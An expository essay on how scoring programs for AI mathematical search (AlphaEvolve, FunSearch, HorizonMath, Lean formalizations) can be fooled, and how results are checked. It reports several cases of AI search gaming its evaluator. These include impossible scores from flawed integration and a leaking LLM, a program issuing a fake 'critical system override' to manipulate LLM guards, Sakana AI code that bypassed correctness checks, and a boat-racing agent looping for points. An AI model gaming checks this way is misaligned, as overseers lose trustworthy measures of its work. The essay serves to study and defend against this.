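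The rounding matters because a tiny error doesn't prove that an exact decomposition with the same number of terms exists. Some tensors can be approximated as closely as one likes by decompositions with fewer terms than any exact one. An evaluator that accepted small errors could therefore report a method that doesn't exist.

AlphaEvolve could even rewrite the error measure that its algorithm used internally. Among other changes, it added random noise to the target, which made the target values slightly wrong. This would have been a serious fault in an evaluator, but here it affected only how the algorithm searched, because the finished decomposition still had to be exact.

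The result proves that 48 multiplications are enough for any two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. It doesn't show whether 47 would be enough, and it can't show whether the method was new. It is also weak evidence of speed, since the score doesn't count additions. For matrices of real numbers, the method probably needs no fewer multiplications than Strassen's 49, because multiplying two complex numbers generally takes at least three real multiplications.

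Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known number of multiplications for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. For 6×6 matrices, for instance, the best method it found used 156 multiplications, although a method with 153 was already known, so a low score shows only that the search didn't find a good object.

Sometimes one finite object also proves something about infinitely many cases. A difference basis for *n* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for *n* = 6. For each *n*, take the smallest such set, square its size and divide by *n*. Mathematicians had already proved that these ratios approach a limit as *n* grows, and that no ratio is below this limit. A single difference basis therefore gives an upper bound on the limit, so the evaluator only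 had to check one. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390, but only after they showed it code for a known family of sets.

### Numerical approximations: spheres, functions and volumes

Many of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried involve distances, integrals or areas, which a computer often calculates only approximately. How close the resulting score comes to a proof varies widely by problem.

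In the 11-dimensional arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere, every sphere has radius 1, so the centre of each outer sphere is at distance 2 from the middle. Two spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. The evaluator added a penalty of 2 − *d* for every pair of centres at a distance *d* below 2, so a total of 0 would mean a valid arrangement. With ordinary computer arithmetic, the total often stays slightly above 0.

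If no valid arrangement of 593 spheres existed, the smallest possible penalty would be above 0. Nobody knows in advance how far above, so even a penalty of 10⁻²⁰ does not by itself prove that a valid arrangement exists. Georgiev and colleagues needed a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

One way to do this is to use a set of points, none at the origin, in which any two are at least as far apart as the most distant point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by two of the points and the origin, the side between the two points is then at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. Spheres placed in the directions of these points therefore form a valid arrangement, because 60° is the smallest angle at which two spheres don't overlap. If the coordinates are whole numbers, a program can compare the squared distances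 without rounding, which makes the check exact rather than approximate.

**Step functions.** Another approach is to restrict the candidates so that the calculation is exact from the start. One problem concerns functions *f* that are never negative and are 0 outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The autoconvolution of *f* at *t* is the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*t* − *x*) over all *x*. The problem asks for the largest constant *C* such that the maximum of the autoconvolution is always at least *C* times the square of the integral of *f*. Any single function gives an upper bound on *C*:

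- If *f* is 1 on the whole interval, its integral is 1/2 and the maximum is also 1/2, so *C* is at most (1/2)/(1/4) = 2.
- If *f* is 1 on the left half and 1/2 on the right half, its integral is 3/8 and the maximum is 1/4, so *C* is at most 16/9, or about 1.78.

The autoconvolution of a step function with steps of equal width is made of straight segments. Its maximum is at one of the corners, so the evaluator has to compute only finitely many values. The score is a proven upper bound, apart from rounding errors, which exact fractions would remove. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. The best known lower bound is 1.28, so the true constant could still be much smaller.

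In an earlier attempt at a related problem, the team allowed arbitrary functions and calculated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve exploited the approximation to get impossibly high scores.

In a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the evaluator had to find the last place where a function changes sign. Many candidates touch 0 at several points without crossing it. A small rounding error can make such a function appear to dip below 0, or hide a real dip, and either mistake can move the computed position of the last sign change a long way. Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic, which made it what they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. The best bound they list is about 0.3216, weaker than the 0.3102 that other mathematicians had announced.

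The scores are least certain where the evaluator used random sampling. One example is a three-dimensional version of the Kakeya needle problem, where the goal is to arrange many thin, slanted prisms so that they overlap as much as possible and fill little space. The evaluator estimated the volume they filled by picking random points and counting how many fell inside a prism.

If the prisms fill 10% of a box, a million random points will give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.03 percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a large improvement. But when a search compares thousands of candidates, the winner is likely to be one whose volume the evaluator happened to underestimate. In the two-dimensional version, the team also calculated areas with a geometry program and used sampling to check the results.

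AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional arrangements had smaller estimated volumes than an earlier construction in the cases the team tested, up to 64 × 64 prisms. Proving that the volumes are smaller would require a guaranteed limit on the error in each estimate. Proving a general result about how the volume shrinks as the number of prisms grows would require a construction that works for any number, which the team was still looking for.

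### Samples and simulators: bin packing and scheduling

In online bin packing, a program has to put each item into a bin before it sees the next one, and it should use as few bins as possible for items of different sizes. FunSearch evolved the function that ranks the bins. The program around that function offered it only bins with enough room, so every packing was valid. The evaluator counted the bins used on sample lists of items.

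The choice of samples decides which rule looks better. Two well-known rules are first fit, which uses the earliest bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. With bins of size 10, they compare as follows:

| Items, in order of arrival | First fit | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 3, 6 | 3 bins | 2 bins |
| 5, 6, 2, 4, 3 | 2 bins | 3 bins |

An evaluator with only the first list would score best fit higher, and one with only the second would score first fit higher. A good score on thousands of lists is much better evidence, but only about lists of that type. Georgiev and colleagues credit FunSearch with "more effective bin-packing algorithms", which is a claim about test results, not a theorem about every possible list.

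**Data-centre scheduling** is a version of the same problem with two resources. Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to consider both processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines for each job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The function it found is

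score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function favours machines on which a job uses both resources evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 8 processors and 5 gigabytes free scores about −4.6. The job would leave the second machine with 6 free processors but only 1 gigabyte of memory, so Borg ranks the first machine higher.

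During the search, a simulator replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. If the simulator was accurate, a high score meant that the function would have wasted less capacity on those workloads. Google DeepMind then tested the function on more recent data that the search had not used, which made it less likely that the function suited only the original workloads. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* now recommends a similar test to customers. Google later put the function into use across all its data centres and reported a measured gain of 0.7% in computing resources, which it said confirmed the simulator's prediction.

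Google DeepMind calls the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction", because Borg ranks only machines that it has already found able to run the job. A bad function could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. The other engineering projects in the same paper had different safeguards:

| Task | What AlphaEvolve could change | Safeguard against wrong results | Reported result |
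|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in AI training | How the program divides the matrices into blocks | The underlying calculation stays the same | 23% faster on average |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | The description of the circuit | Verification methods and a check by the chip's designers | Unnecessary bits removed |
| Attention, a central calculation in language models | The compiled code itself | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then expert review | 32% faster |

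The attention code needed the most checking afterwards, because AlphaEvolve could change the calculation itself. Random tests catch common errors, but code that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them. Google DeepMind therefore had experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The chip circuit improvement was also correct, but design tools used later in the process found it independently, so AlphaEvolve's main contribution was finding it earlier.

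Sample-based scores also appear in pure mathematics. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to study Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Each Latin square is either even or odd, and he wanted a rule that pairs even squares with odd ones. His evaluators could test a rule only on a fixed collection of squares. They typically relabelled each test case at random several times and used the worst score, or one close to it, to keep AlphaEvolve from finding rules that depended on irrelevant labels. He presents the results as conjectures, because a rule that works on every test square could still fail on a larger one.

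### From a score to a proof: Kakeya sets

In the search for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the evaluator counted the points of each set exactly, but only for a sample of primes.

One of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. All calculations are modulo *p*. Let *S* be the set of squares, including 0. For *p* = 5, *S* is {0, 1, 4}. Let *g* = (*p* − 1)/4. The main part of the Kakeya set consists of all points (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which both

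*y* + *x*² + *g* + *z* and *y* + *x*² + *g* − *z*

are in *S*. A smaller part lies in the plane *x* = 0.

A good score could not rule out that the construction fails at the next prime. A short argument does, because it never uses a particular value of *p*:

1. Take a line in the direction (1, *a*, *b*). Its points have the form (*t*, *y*₀ + *at*, *z*₀ + *bt*).
2. For these points, the two expressions become *t*² + (*a* + *b*)*t* + (*y*₀ + *g* + *z*₀) and *t*² + (*a* − *b*)*t* + (*y*₀ + *g* − *z*₀).
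3. Choose *y*₀ and *z*₀ so that the expressions equal (*t* + (*a* + *b*)/2)² and (*t* + (*a* − *b*)/2)². This is always possible, because it only requires solving two simple equations for *y*₀ and *z*₀.
4. Both expressions are now squares for every *t*, so the whole line is in the set.

The remaining directions lie in the plane *x* = 0, where the smaller part of the set contains the necessary lines for similar reasons.

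Counting the points is harder because the two parts overlap. Georgiev and colleagues give the bound as *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the space, and a direct count of the set gives the same number. The first two terms were known from earlier work, so the improvement is only in the lower-order terms.

The team compared Deep Think's formulas for the sizes of such sets with the sizes they had computed for several primes. Two different cubic formulas can agree at no more than three values, so a match at many primes is strong evidence for a formula if the true size is also cubic. But that condition is part of what needs proof. AlphaProof's Lean proof removed this doubt for one construction. The proof was possible because the argument, though long, was fairly elementary, and Mathlib already contained everything it needed.

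In four dimensions, the mathematicians could no longer test Deep Think's formula against computed sizes. Its proof uses elliptic curves, and the formula includes an error term of at most some unspecified multiple of *p*^(3/2). A large enough multiple would make the formula fit any finite list of sizes. The mathematicians therefore relied only on their check by hand, which they also used in five dimensions.

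## How search finds the errors in a scoring program

The Kakeya constructions scored well on a sample of primes and also worked for infinitely many others. Elsewhere in the same project, some high scores came from flaws in the evaluator, a problem Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". They mention evaluators that test only at separate points a condition that must hold everywhere, and cheap language models that give unreliable answers.

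A search can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without the intention that the word "cheating" suggests. If the flaw raises a program's score slightly, AlphaEvolve produces more variants of that program, and the variants that benefit more from the flaw score even higher.

### A condition tested at eleven points

Suppose a problem asks for a function *f* on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible average. The answer is the function that is 0 everywhere. An evaluator can't try every *x*, so a programmer has it test 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and reject any function that is negative at one of these points. Now consider

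*f*(*x*) = −sin²(10π*x*).

The sine is 0 at every multiple of 0.1, so *f* passes all 11 tests. But the sine is 1 at *x* = 0.05, where *f* is −1. The average of *f* is −1/2, lower than the average of any valid function. Multiplying *f* by a million lowers the average to −500,000, and the function still passes.

A finer grid only changes which functions wrongly pass. Steps of 0.01 catch this function but not −sin²(100π*x*). Random test points would almost certainly catch both, but they can miss a narrow dip. If a function is negative only on an interval of length 0.0001, 1,000 random points will miss it about 90% of the time.

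A proven limit on how fast *f* changes lets the evaluator bound its values between test points. Suppose someone has proved that *f* never changes by more than *L* per unit of *x*, and neighbouring test points are *h* apart. Every point is within *h*/2 of a test point, so *f* can't fall more than *Lh*/2 below the lowest tested value. For the function above, *L* is 10π, or about 31.4. With *h* = 0.1, the evaluator can guarantee only that *f* is at least −1.57, so it has to reject the function. A good function with the same *L* whose tested values are all at least 0.1 would need about 158 test points to be accepted. In three dimensions, a grid with the same spacing has almost four million points.

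**Interval arithmetic** calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take *x*² − *x* + 0.3, whose smallest value is 0.05. If *x* is between 0 and 1, so is *x*², and the computed range for the whole expression is −0.7 to 1.3. This range is correct but too wide to show that the expression is never negative, because the calculation treats *x*² and *x* as unrelated. If the interval is cut into ten equal pieces and a range is calculated for each, some ranges still go below 0. With 20 pieces, none do, which proves that the expression is never negative between 0 and 1.

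**Exact arithmetic** uses fractions instead of rounded decimals. It removes rounding errors but not the gaps between test points. For example, −sin²(10π*x*) is exactly 0 at all 11 test points and negative between them. For polynomials with rational coefficients, exact methods can count the roots in an interval and so determine the sign throughout it. But the numerators and denominators get long quickly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 has a denominator with 40 digits.

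Functions that touch 0 without crossing it, like those in the Fourier transform problem, are difficult for the first two methods because even a tiny error margin includes negative values. Such functions also appeared when Georgiev and colleagues looked for upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space, and the evaluator for that problem needed extended precision and rational arithmetic.

### Errors that favour the search

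A sampling error does the most damage when it makes candidates look better than they are. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1 whose largest absolute value on the unit circle is as small as possible. The evaluator computed each polynomial's absolute value at evenly spaced points on the circle. The largest sampled value can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it, so every sampling error improved the score.

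Georgiev and colleagues checked the finished polynomials on denser sets of points, which makes a large error unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A theorem of Sergei Bernstein could give a proven bound, because it limits how fast a polynomial can change on the circle. For a polynomial of degree 100, about 31,400 evenly spaced points guarantee that the true maximum is at most about 1% above the sampled one.

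The team sometimes avoided the difficulty by restricting the candidates. In a problem about points and lines, rounding errors can change whether the program counts a point as lying on a line, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This makes the check exact, but some arrangements don't fit on such a grid, so AlphaEvolve could not have found them.

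Guaranteeing a score can mean reporting a lower one. A three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the team instead represented the object by small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only cells that provably stayed inside the corridor. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which is still above their estimate of 1.7699 for the better of two earlier designs.

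### Scores better than the proven optimum

AlphaEvolve exploited numerical integration in the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave it. The goal was to find a function *f* for which the smallest value of the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*), for *t* between 0 and 1, is as large as possible relative to the square of the integral of |*f*|. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the approximate integrals badly wrong. The team now recommends the step functions that worked in similar problems.

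Another impossible score came from a problem about graphs. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are joined by an edge, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. For very large graphs, the mathematician Alexander Razborov proved how low the triangle density can be for each edge density. Two standard examples are on his curve:

- Divide the points into two equal groups and join every pair from different groups. The edge density is 1/2 and there are no triangles.
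- Do the same with three equal groups. The edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9.

AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 such examples. The evaluator plotted them, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which was supposed to be small. This area was soon smaller than the area under Razborov's curve.

Every example was valid, but the evaluator wrongly counted all the points on the straight lines between them as possible too. Halfway between the two examples above, at an edge density of 7/12, the line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111. The lowest possible triangle density there is about 0.119, because the curve bulges upwards between the two points. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

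The team replaced the lines with a proven bound. When the edge density rises, the lowest possible triangle density can't fall, and it rises by at most three times as much. The new evaluator used these facts to draw a boundary that never runs below the true curve. For points on the curve that are 0.01 apart, the boundary is too high by at most 0.03. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve's results approached the correct curve.

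In this experiment, the team deliberately did not tell AlphaEvolve what problem it was solving. It received a score and a request for 100 lists of numbers, so its instructions could not have shown that the low area was wrong. But even a clear description doesn't help if the score doesn't match it. Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid under certain conditions. The prompt requested a construction for grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for those sizes and unreliable for the others.

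Testing more sizes isn't always possible. In a problem about sums and products of numbers modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve found sets that were slightly better than the best known growth rate allows, for primes near a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement was an effect of small sizes and would vanish as the sets grew. The sets had about 30,000 members, and the relevant quantity depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of that size. Doubling this double logarithm would take a set with more than 10⁴⁶ members.

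### Language models inside the evaluator

In two experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs query other language models. In one, a game, the program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It gained 1,000 points for each correct answer and lost 1 point each time it looked up the function's value at a single *x*. It lost 10 points each time it sent a simple question to a language model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it completely.

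Each program had to play the game with about a hundred functions, which meant asking hundreds of questions, so the team could afford only a very cheap model. The model sometimes revealed the function by mistake. When a program asked whether the function was periodic, the model's answer might begin with a comment that this was easy to decide for 1/(*x* + 6). Soon the highest-scoring programs were the ones that got the model to make this mistake fastest.

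The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model still gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. The evolved programs did better than programs that could not query the model, but were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The other experiment used a logic puzzle with three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. The evaluator averaged the winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards.

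Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It scored only $83, because the models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about what they would say if asked something else. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulating the models, and its final program announced "a critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth from then on, which earned the full $110.

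A guard who really always lies would ignore such an order, so the final program does not solve the puzzle, although the strategy that scored $83 does. The evaluator had marked down a correct solution and then given an incorrect one a perfect score.

### Tolerances and penalties

Computers round most numbers, so an evaluator that requires exact equality may reject correct answers. Programmers therefore often allow a tolerance, a small amount by which a candidate may break a rule. A search for the highest score will tend to find candidates that break the rule by the full tolerance.

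One of the problems Georgiev and colleagues tested asks how far a stack of *n* identical blocks of length 1 can reach over the edge of a table. The known limit is half of *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The evaluator they print requires the centre of gravity of the whole stack to lie at least a small distance τ inside the table's edge. But it also lets the centre of gravity of the upper blocks lie up to τ beyond the edge of the block below. If a candidate uses this allowance at every level, its score can come arbitrarily close to

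*H*/2 + τ(*H* − 2).

With four or more blocks, *H* is greater than 2, so the evaluator accepts stacks that would fall. With 1,000 blocks, the excess is about 5.5τ. AlphaEvolve's final program did not exploit this and stayed 2τ below the true limit to ensure that it passed the stricter test at the table's edge.

An excess of a few τ doesn't matter for a problem with a known answer, but it can decide who holds a record. AlphaEvolve set a record for packing 26 circles of any size into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Suppose an evaluator lets circles overlap each other or cross the sides by up to 10⁻⁶. Reducing every radius by 10⁻⁶ repairs any such arrangement and lowers the sum by 0.000026. A record that leads by more than this still leads after the repair, but a smaller lead may come entirely from the tolerance.

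AlphaEvolve's original record improved the third decimal place, and the team had shortened the published numbers to that precision. Two later works, one a post on the software company FICO's blog, improved on the record in later decimal places. AlphaEvolve then overtook them in a brief new experiment. Georgiev and colleagues do not report whether these later records also hold with no tolerance. Anyone with the full coordinates can find out by treating them as exact decimals and checking 325 pairs of circles and 104 distances to the sides.

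A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. The evaluator computed an error that is 0 only for a true design, but counted any error below 10⁻⁸ as a success. AlphaEvolve found point sets that would improve on the known results, including one with 198 points for degree 19. The team calls these sets high-precision candidates and left to future work an interval-arithmetic program that could prove a true design exists nearby.

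Penalties can also go wrong, because breaking a rule may improve the score by more than the penalty worsens it. When AlphaEvolve packed copies of a shape into a larger copy, the score was the size of the container plus the area of any overlaps, with lower scores being better. If two corners overlap to a depth of 0.01, the shared area may be only about 0.0001, while the container may shrink by almost 0.01. Simply adding the shared area would then reward the overlap. Georgiev and colleagues write that they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal packing could contain overlapping shapes.

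They built similar precautions into other evaluators:

| Goal | A misleading way to a good score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance | Crowd some corners together, so that their distances to the rest are nearly equal | Divide the error by the square of the shortest side |
| Cylinders that all touch one another | Make them nearly parallel, which magnifies rounding errors | Require all contacts to lie inside a fixed cube |
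| Points that don't form a convex polygon with *k* corners | Put three points almost on a line | Reject points that are too close together and triangles that are too thin |
| A large set of numbers up to *N* in which *ab* + 1 always has a square factor | Include a few forbidden pairs | Subtract 1 for each forbidden pair from a score that is otherwise at most 1 |

The last precaution is the safest because the penalty for one forbidden pair is always at least as large as the total the whole set can score. A positive score therefore proves that the set is valid. The cylinder and point rules can reject valid answers, such as cylinders that touch outside the cube.

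### The luckiest of a thousand candidates

Random errors can produce a false record even if no candidate exploits them. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and the evaluator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score. The average error is 0, but the search reports the best score, which belongs to the candidate with the most favourable error. On average, that score exceeds the true score by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. The excess is about 1.5 standard deviations with ten candidates and 4.9 with a million.

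In the three-dimensional needle problem, if prisms fill 10% of a box, an estimate of that share from a million random points has a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points. The best-scoring of 1,000 such arrangements would appear to fill about 9.9%, so someone might report an improvement that doesn't exist.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better than average and lucky. If true quality and scoring error are normally distributed and vary by the same amount, about half of the winner's lead over the average score is luck.

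Scoring the winner again with new random points gives an unbiased estimate of its true score. This takes much less computation than making every score more precise, since halving the error takes four times as many points. But the search must not use the new points. If the evaluator uses the same random points for every candidate, they act like a fixed grid, and the search can find prisms that avoid them.

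Scores on the guards' puzzle were noisy too. One arrangement in which the player won nothing instead of $110 lowered the average over 36 arrangements by about $3. Some of the steps from $83 to $110 may therefore have been luck, but the perfect score in all 36 arrangements was not.

### Faster code and video games

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The company reported that some of the code was many times faster than standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the evaluator's correctness check in some cases, and it withdrew the affected claims.

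Speed tests are vulnerable to this because the fastest program is one that does no work. For example, if the correct answer is still in the computer's memory from an earlier run, a program may pass the comparison by returning that answer. As with the integrals, a known limit can expose the error, since no program can carry out more operations per second than the chip allows.

In an older example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and scored more than human players without finishing the race.

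### Evaluators for unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is one of two benchmarks that use evaluators to test AI systems on open mathematical problems. It has 50 problems from working mathematicians, each with its own checking program. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

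These programs might have rejected a correct answer, whereas in most of AlphaEvolve's cases the error was to accept a wrong one. A rejected correct answer is harder to notice, because people are unlikely to investigate a failure on a problem they expect to be hard. The organisers estimate that 5 to 20 of the 50 problems (10% to 40%) have no solution of the required kind. A failure may therefore be due to the system's limits, a problem with no such solution, or an error in the checking program.

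Some of HorizonMath's 101 problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a long decimal. The closed form of 1.644934…, for example, is π²/6. The evaluator compares the value of a proposed formula with a very precise reference value. But a program that contains the decimal, or finds it by numerical trial and error, would also match. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to read each answer and reject such shortcuts.

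This judge can accept bad answers and reject good ones. A fraction of two very long whole numbers looks like a formula but can encode any decimal. Given what happened with the guards, letting a long search optimise its answers against the judge would also be unwise.

Even a formula that was not built to exploit the scoring program can match the reference value by coincidence. The natural logarithm of 640320³ + 744, divided by the square root of 163, agrees with π to 30 decimal places but does not equal π. A 20-digit reference value would not distinguish the two. Adamczewski and Bloom quote HorizonMath's description of accepted closed forms as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

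They present formal proofs as the better alternative because the same kernel checks every problem. Adamczewski is more cautious in his paper on integer sequences, where he writes that the risk of a misformalized statement resembles the risk that an evaluator has a bug or gives an unforeseen wrong verdict.

### Inspecting a suspicious result

Errors in formal statements and evaluators pose similar risks, but a search finds them differently. Unfaithful formal statements are over-represented among the solved ones because many of them are easy, but the kernel gives no partial credit for a proof that almost works. A graded evaluator gives partial credit, so a candidate that benefits slightly from a flaw scores slightly higher, and the search can move towards the flaw in small steps. A run also tests thousands of candidates with the same evaluator, so even a rare failure is likely to turn up.

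Results scored by a program are often easier to examine than formal proofs. Anyone who suspects the function −sin²(10π*x*) can calculate that its value at 0.05 is −1. If a corrected evaluator rejects the best candidate, it can rescore all the others. If a formal statement misstates the problem, running the kernel again gives the same verdict, so somebody has to compare the statement with the problem.

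Checking a result may require a new program because the object can be too complex to inspect by eye. For one problem about integrals, AlphaEvolve's best function had 50,000 steps and was too irregular to plot clearly. Someone also has to suspect an error before checking for it. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the errors in the integration and triangle problems because the scores were better than a proven limit. In an open problem, the best possible value is usually unknown, so a small false improvement looks just like a real one.

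An unexpected score doesn't always mean that the evaluator is wrong. One problem is to find which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for all polynomials whose roots add up to zero. The team believed they knew the complete set of pairs and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the others. AlphaEvolve ruled out fewer pairs than they expected.

When the team examined the system's polynomials, they found an oversight in their own analysis. Their argument relied on a case in which all the roots are real and have the same absolute value. If the number of roots is odd, such roots can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. For example, five numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't add up to zero. The team proposed sharper inequalities instead, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved them.

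## Ways to check a formal statement or an evaluator

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement is faithful, but people and other programs can look for signs that it isn't. DeepMind uses most of the known methods on its collection of Lean statements. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Mathlib maintainers and outside experts audited the initial problems before the first release in May 2025. Since then, every new statement has had to pass a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Despite these checks, 14 of 100 sampled statements were unfaithful.

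### Expert review

A reviewer reads the Lean code and compares it with the source, which takes knowledge of both Lean and the mathematics. For example, Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets of different sizes, where a coset is a subgroup shifted by a fixed element. The first Lean version used Mathlib's general notion of a partition, which requires the supremum of the parts to be the whole group. The supremum of sets is their union, but the supremum of subgroups is the subgroup they generate, which can be much larger than their union. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate every integer, because 3 − 2 = 1, but their union leaves out numbers such as 1, 5 and 7.

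A group theorist who didn't know Mathlib would probably read the word "partition" without noticing the problem. A Lean expert might notice it, but would be unlikely to notice that Erdős had misstated Problem 75 in one of three papers.

Reviewers also need to know which definitions to read, since a theorem's statement may use definitions from the same project, which use further definitions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that lists the ones that affect what the theorem claims. It includes every definition in the statement and everything those definitions use, but ignores whatever appears only in proofs, because the kernel checks the proofs and they can't change the claim.

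For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, this cuts the list from 227 items to 14. For one version of the prime number theorem, it cuts the list from 309 items to one, the theorem itself, because all the other terms come from Mathlib. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, the average reduction is only 27%. These figures count items, not hours of reading, and the tool assumes that Mathlib's definitions are right.

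Recording who has read which formal statements also helps. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate directory from the proofs, and describes a registry of Lean projects where experts can sign off on the statements.

### Test lemmas

A test lemma is a simple fact that should follow if a definition is right. DeepMind's collection has 2,144 test lemmas, and about 98% have proofs. Another 608 statements develop the basic theory of new definitions. The two groups together make up 36% of the collection.

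A test can catch mistakes like an early one in the collection's Lean definition of polynomial growth. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in *n* steps from a finite set of generators is at most *C* · *nᵈ*, for some constants *C* and *d*. The Lean definition required this for every natural number *n*, including 0. One element, the starting point, is reachable in zero steps, but *C* · 0ᵈ is 0 unless *d* = 0, so *d* had to be 0. The number of reachable elements was then at most *C* for every *n*, so only finite groups met the definition.

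The integers should have polynomial growth, since up to *n* steps of size 1 in either direction reach 2*n* + 1 numbers. Anyone who tried to prove this as a test lemma would have got stuck and found the mistake, but a test on a finite group would have passed without revealing it.

Even a sensible test can miss errors. The collection includes a proof that the even numbers have density 1/2, but this is true of natural, upper and lower density, so the proof can't show which one Erdős meant in Problem 741.

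### Attempts to prove and disprove the statement

The maintainers run AlphaProof not only on the existing collection but also on new submissions before they accept them. Problem 918 shows how this can expose a small slip. It asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every part with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. (ℵ₀ is the countable infinity, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two.) One of the two source papers omits "at most", and so did an internal draft of the Lean statement. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft. A short argument is enough:

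1. Suppose such a graph exists. Take any ℵ₁ of its points and colour them with ℵ₀ colours, so that no edge joins two points of the same colour.
2. Some colour must appear on ℵ₁ points, because countably many countable sets contain only countably many points in total.
3. No edges join the points of that colour, so they form a part with ℵ₁ points and chromatic number 1.
4. The draft requires exactly ℵ₀, so the graph can't exist.

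Other provers find such errors too. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that gives a general language model access to Lean and lets it keep working on a proof. The system attempted 236 targets that the collection listed as open, settled eight, and also found several misformalizations by producing short disproofs. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. The conjecture is about closed three-dimensional spaces, so if the formal statement omitted "closed", for example, ordinary infinite space would be a counterexample. The maintainers have since corrected most of the faulty statements.

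A prover's failure to find a fault in a statement is weak evidence that the statement is correct. The random sample of 100 statements contained four that were unprovable as written. AlphaProof attempted the whole sample ten times at each of two search budgets and never produced a disproof. A statement that is too weak but still difficult is harder to catch, because a prover may fail to settle it either way. If the prover does prove it, the proof may look like a solution to the real problem. The maintainers therefore inspect by hand every result for an open conjecture.

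### Two formalizations and a proof that they agree

Two people can formalize a problem separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. DeepMind encourages contributors to its collection to add several formalizations of the same claim.

An exercise in a textbook by Walter Rudin is to prove that every closed set in a separable metric space, such as the real line, is the union of a perfect set (a closed set without isolated points) and a countable set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare two Lean versions of this exercise from different editions of the ProofNet benchmark. The newer version uses Mathlib's definition of "perfect", while the older one describes the set as closed and equal to its set of cluster points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the two descriptions interchangeable on paper, but add that in Lean somebody would first have to prove them equivalent.

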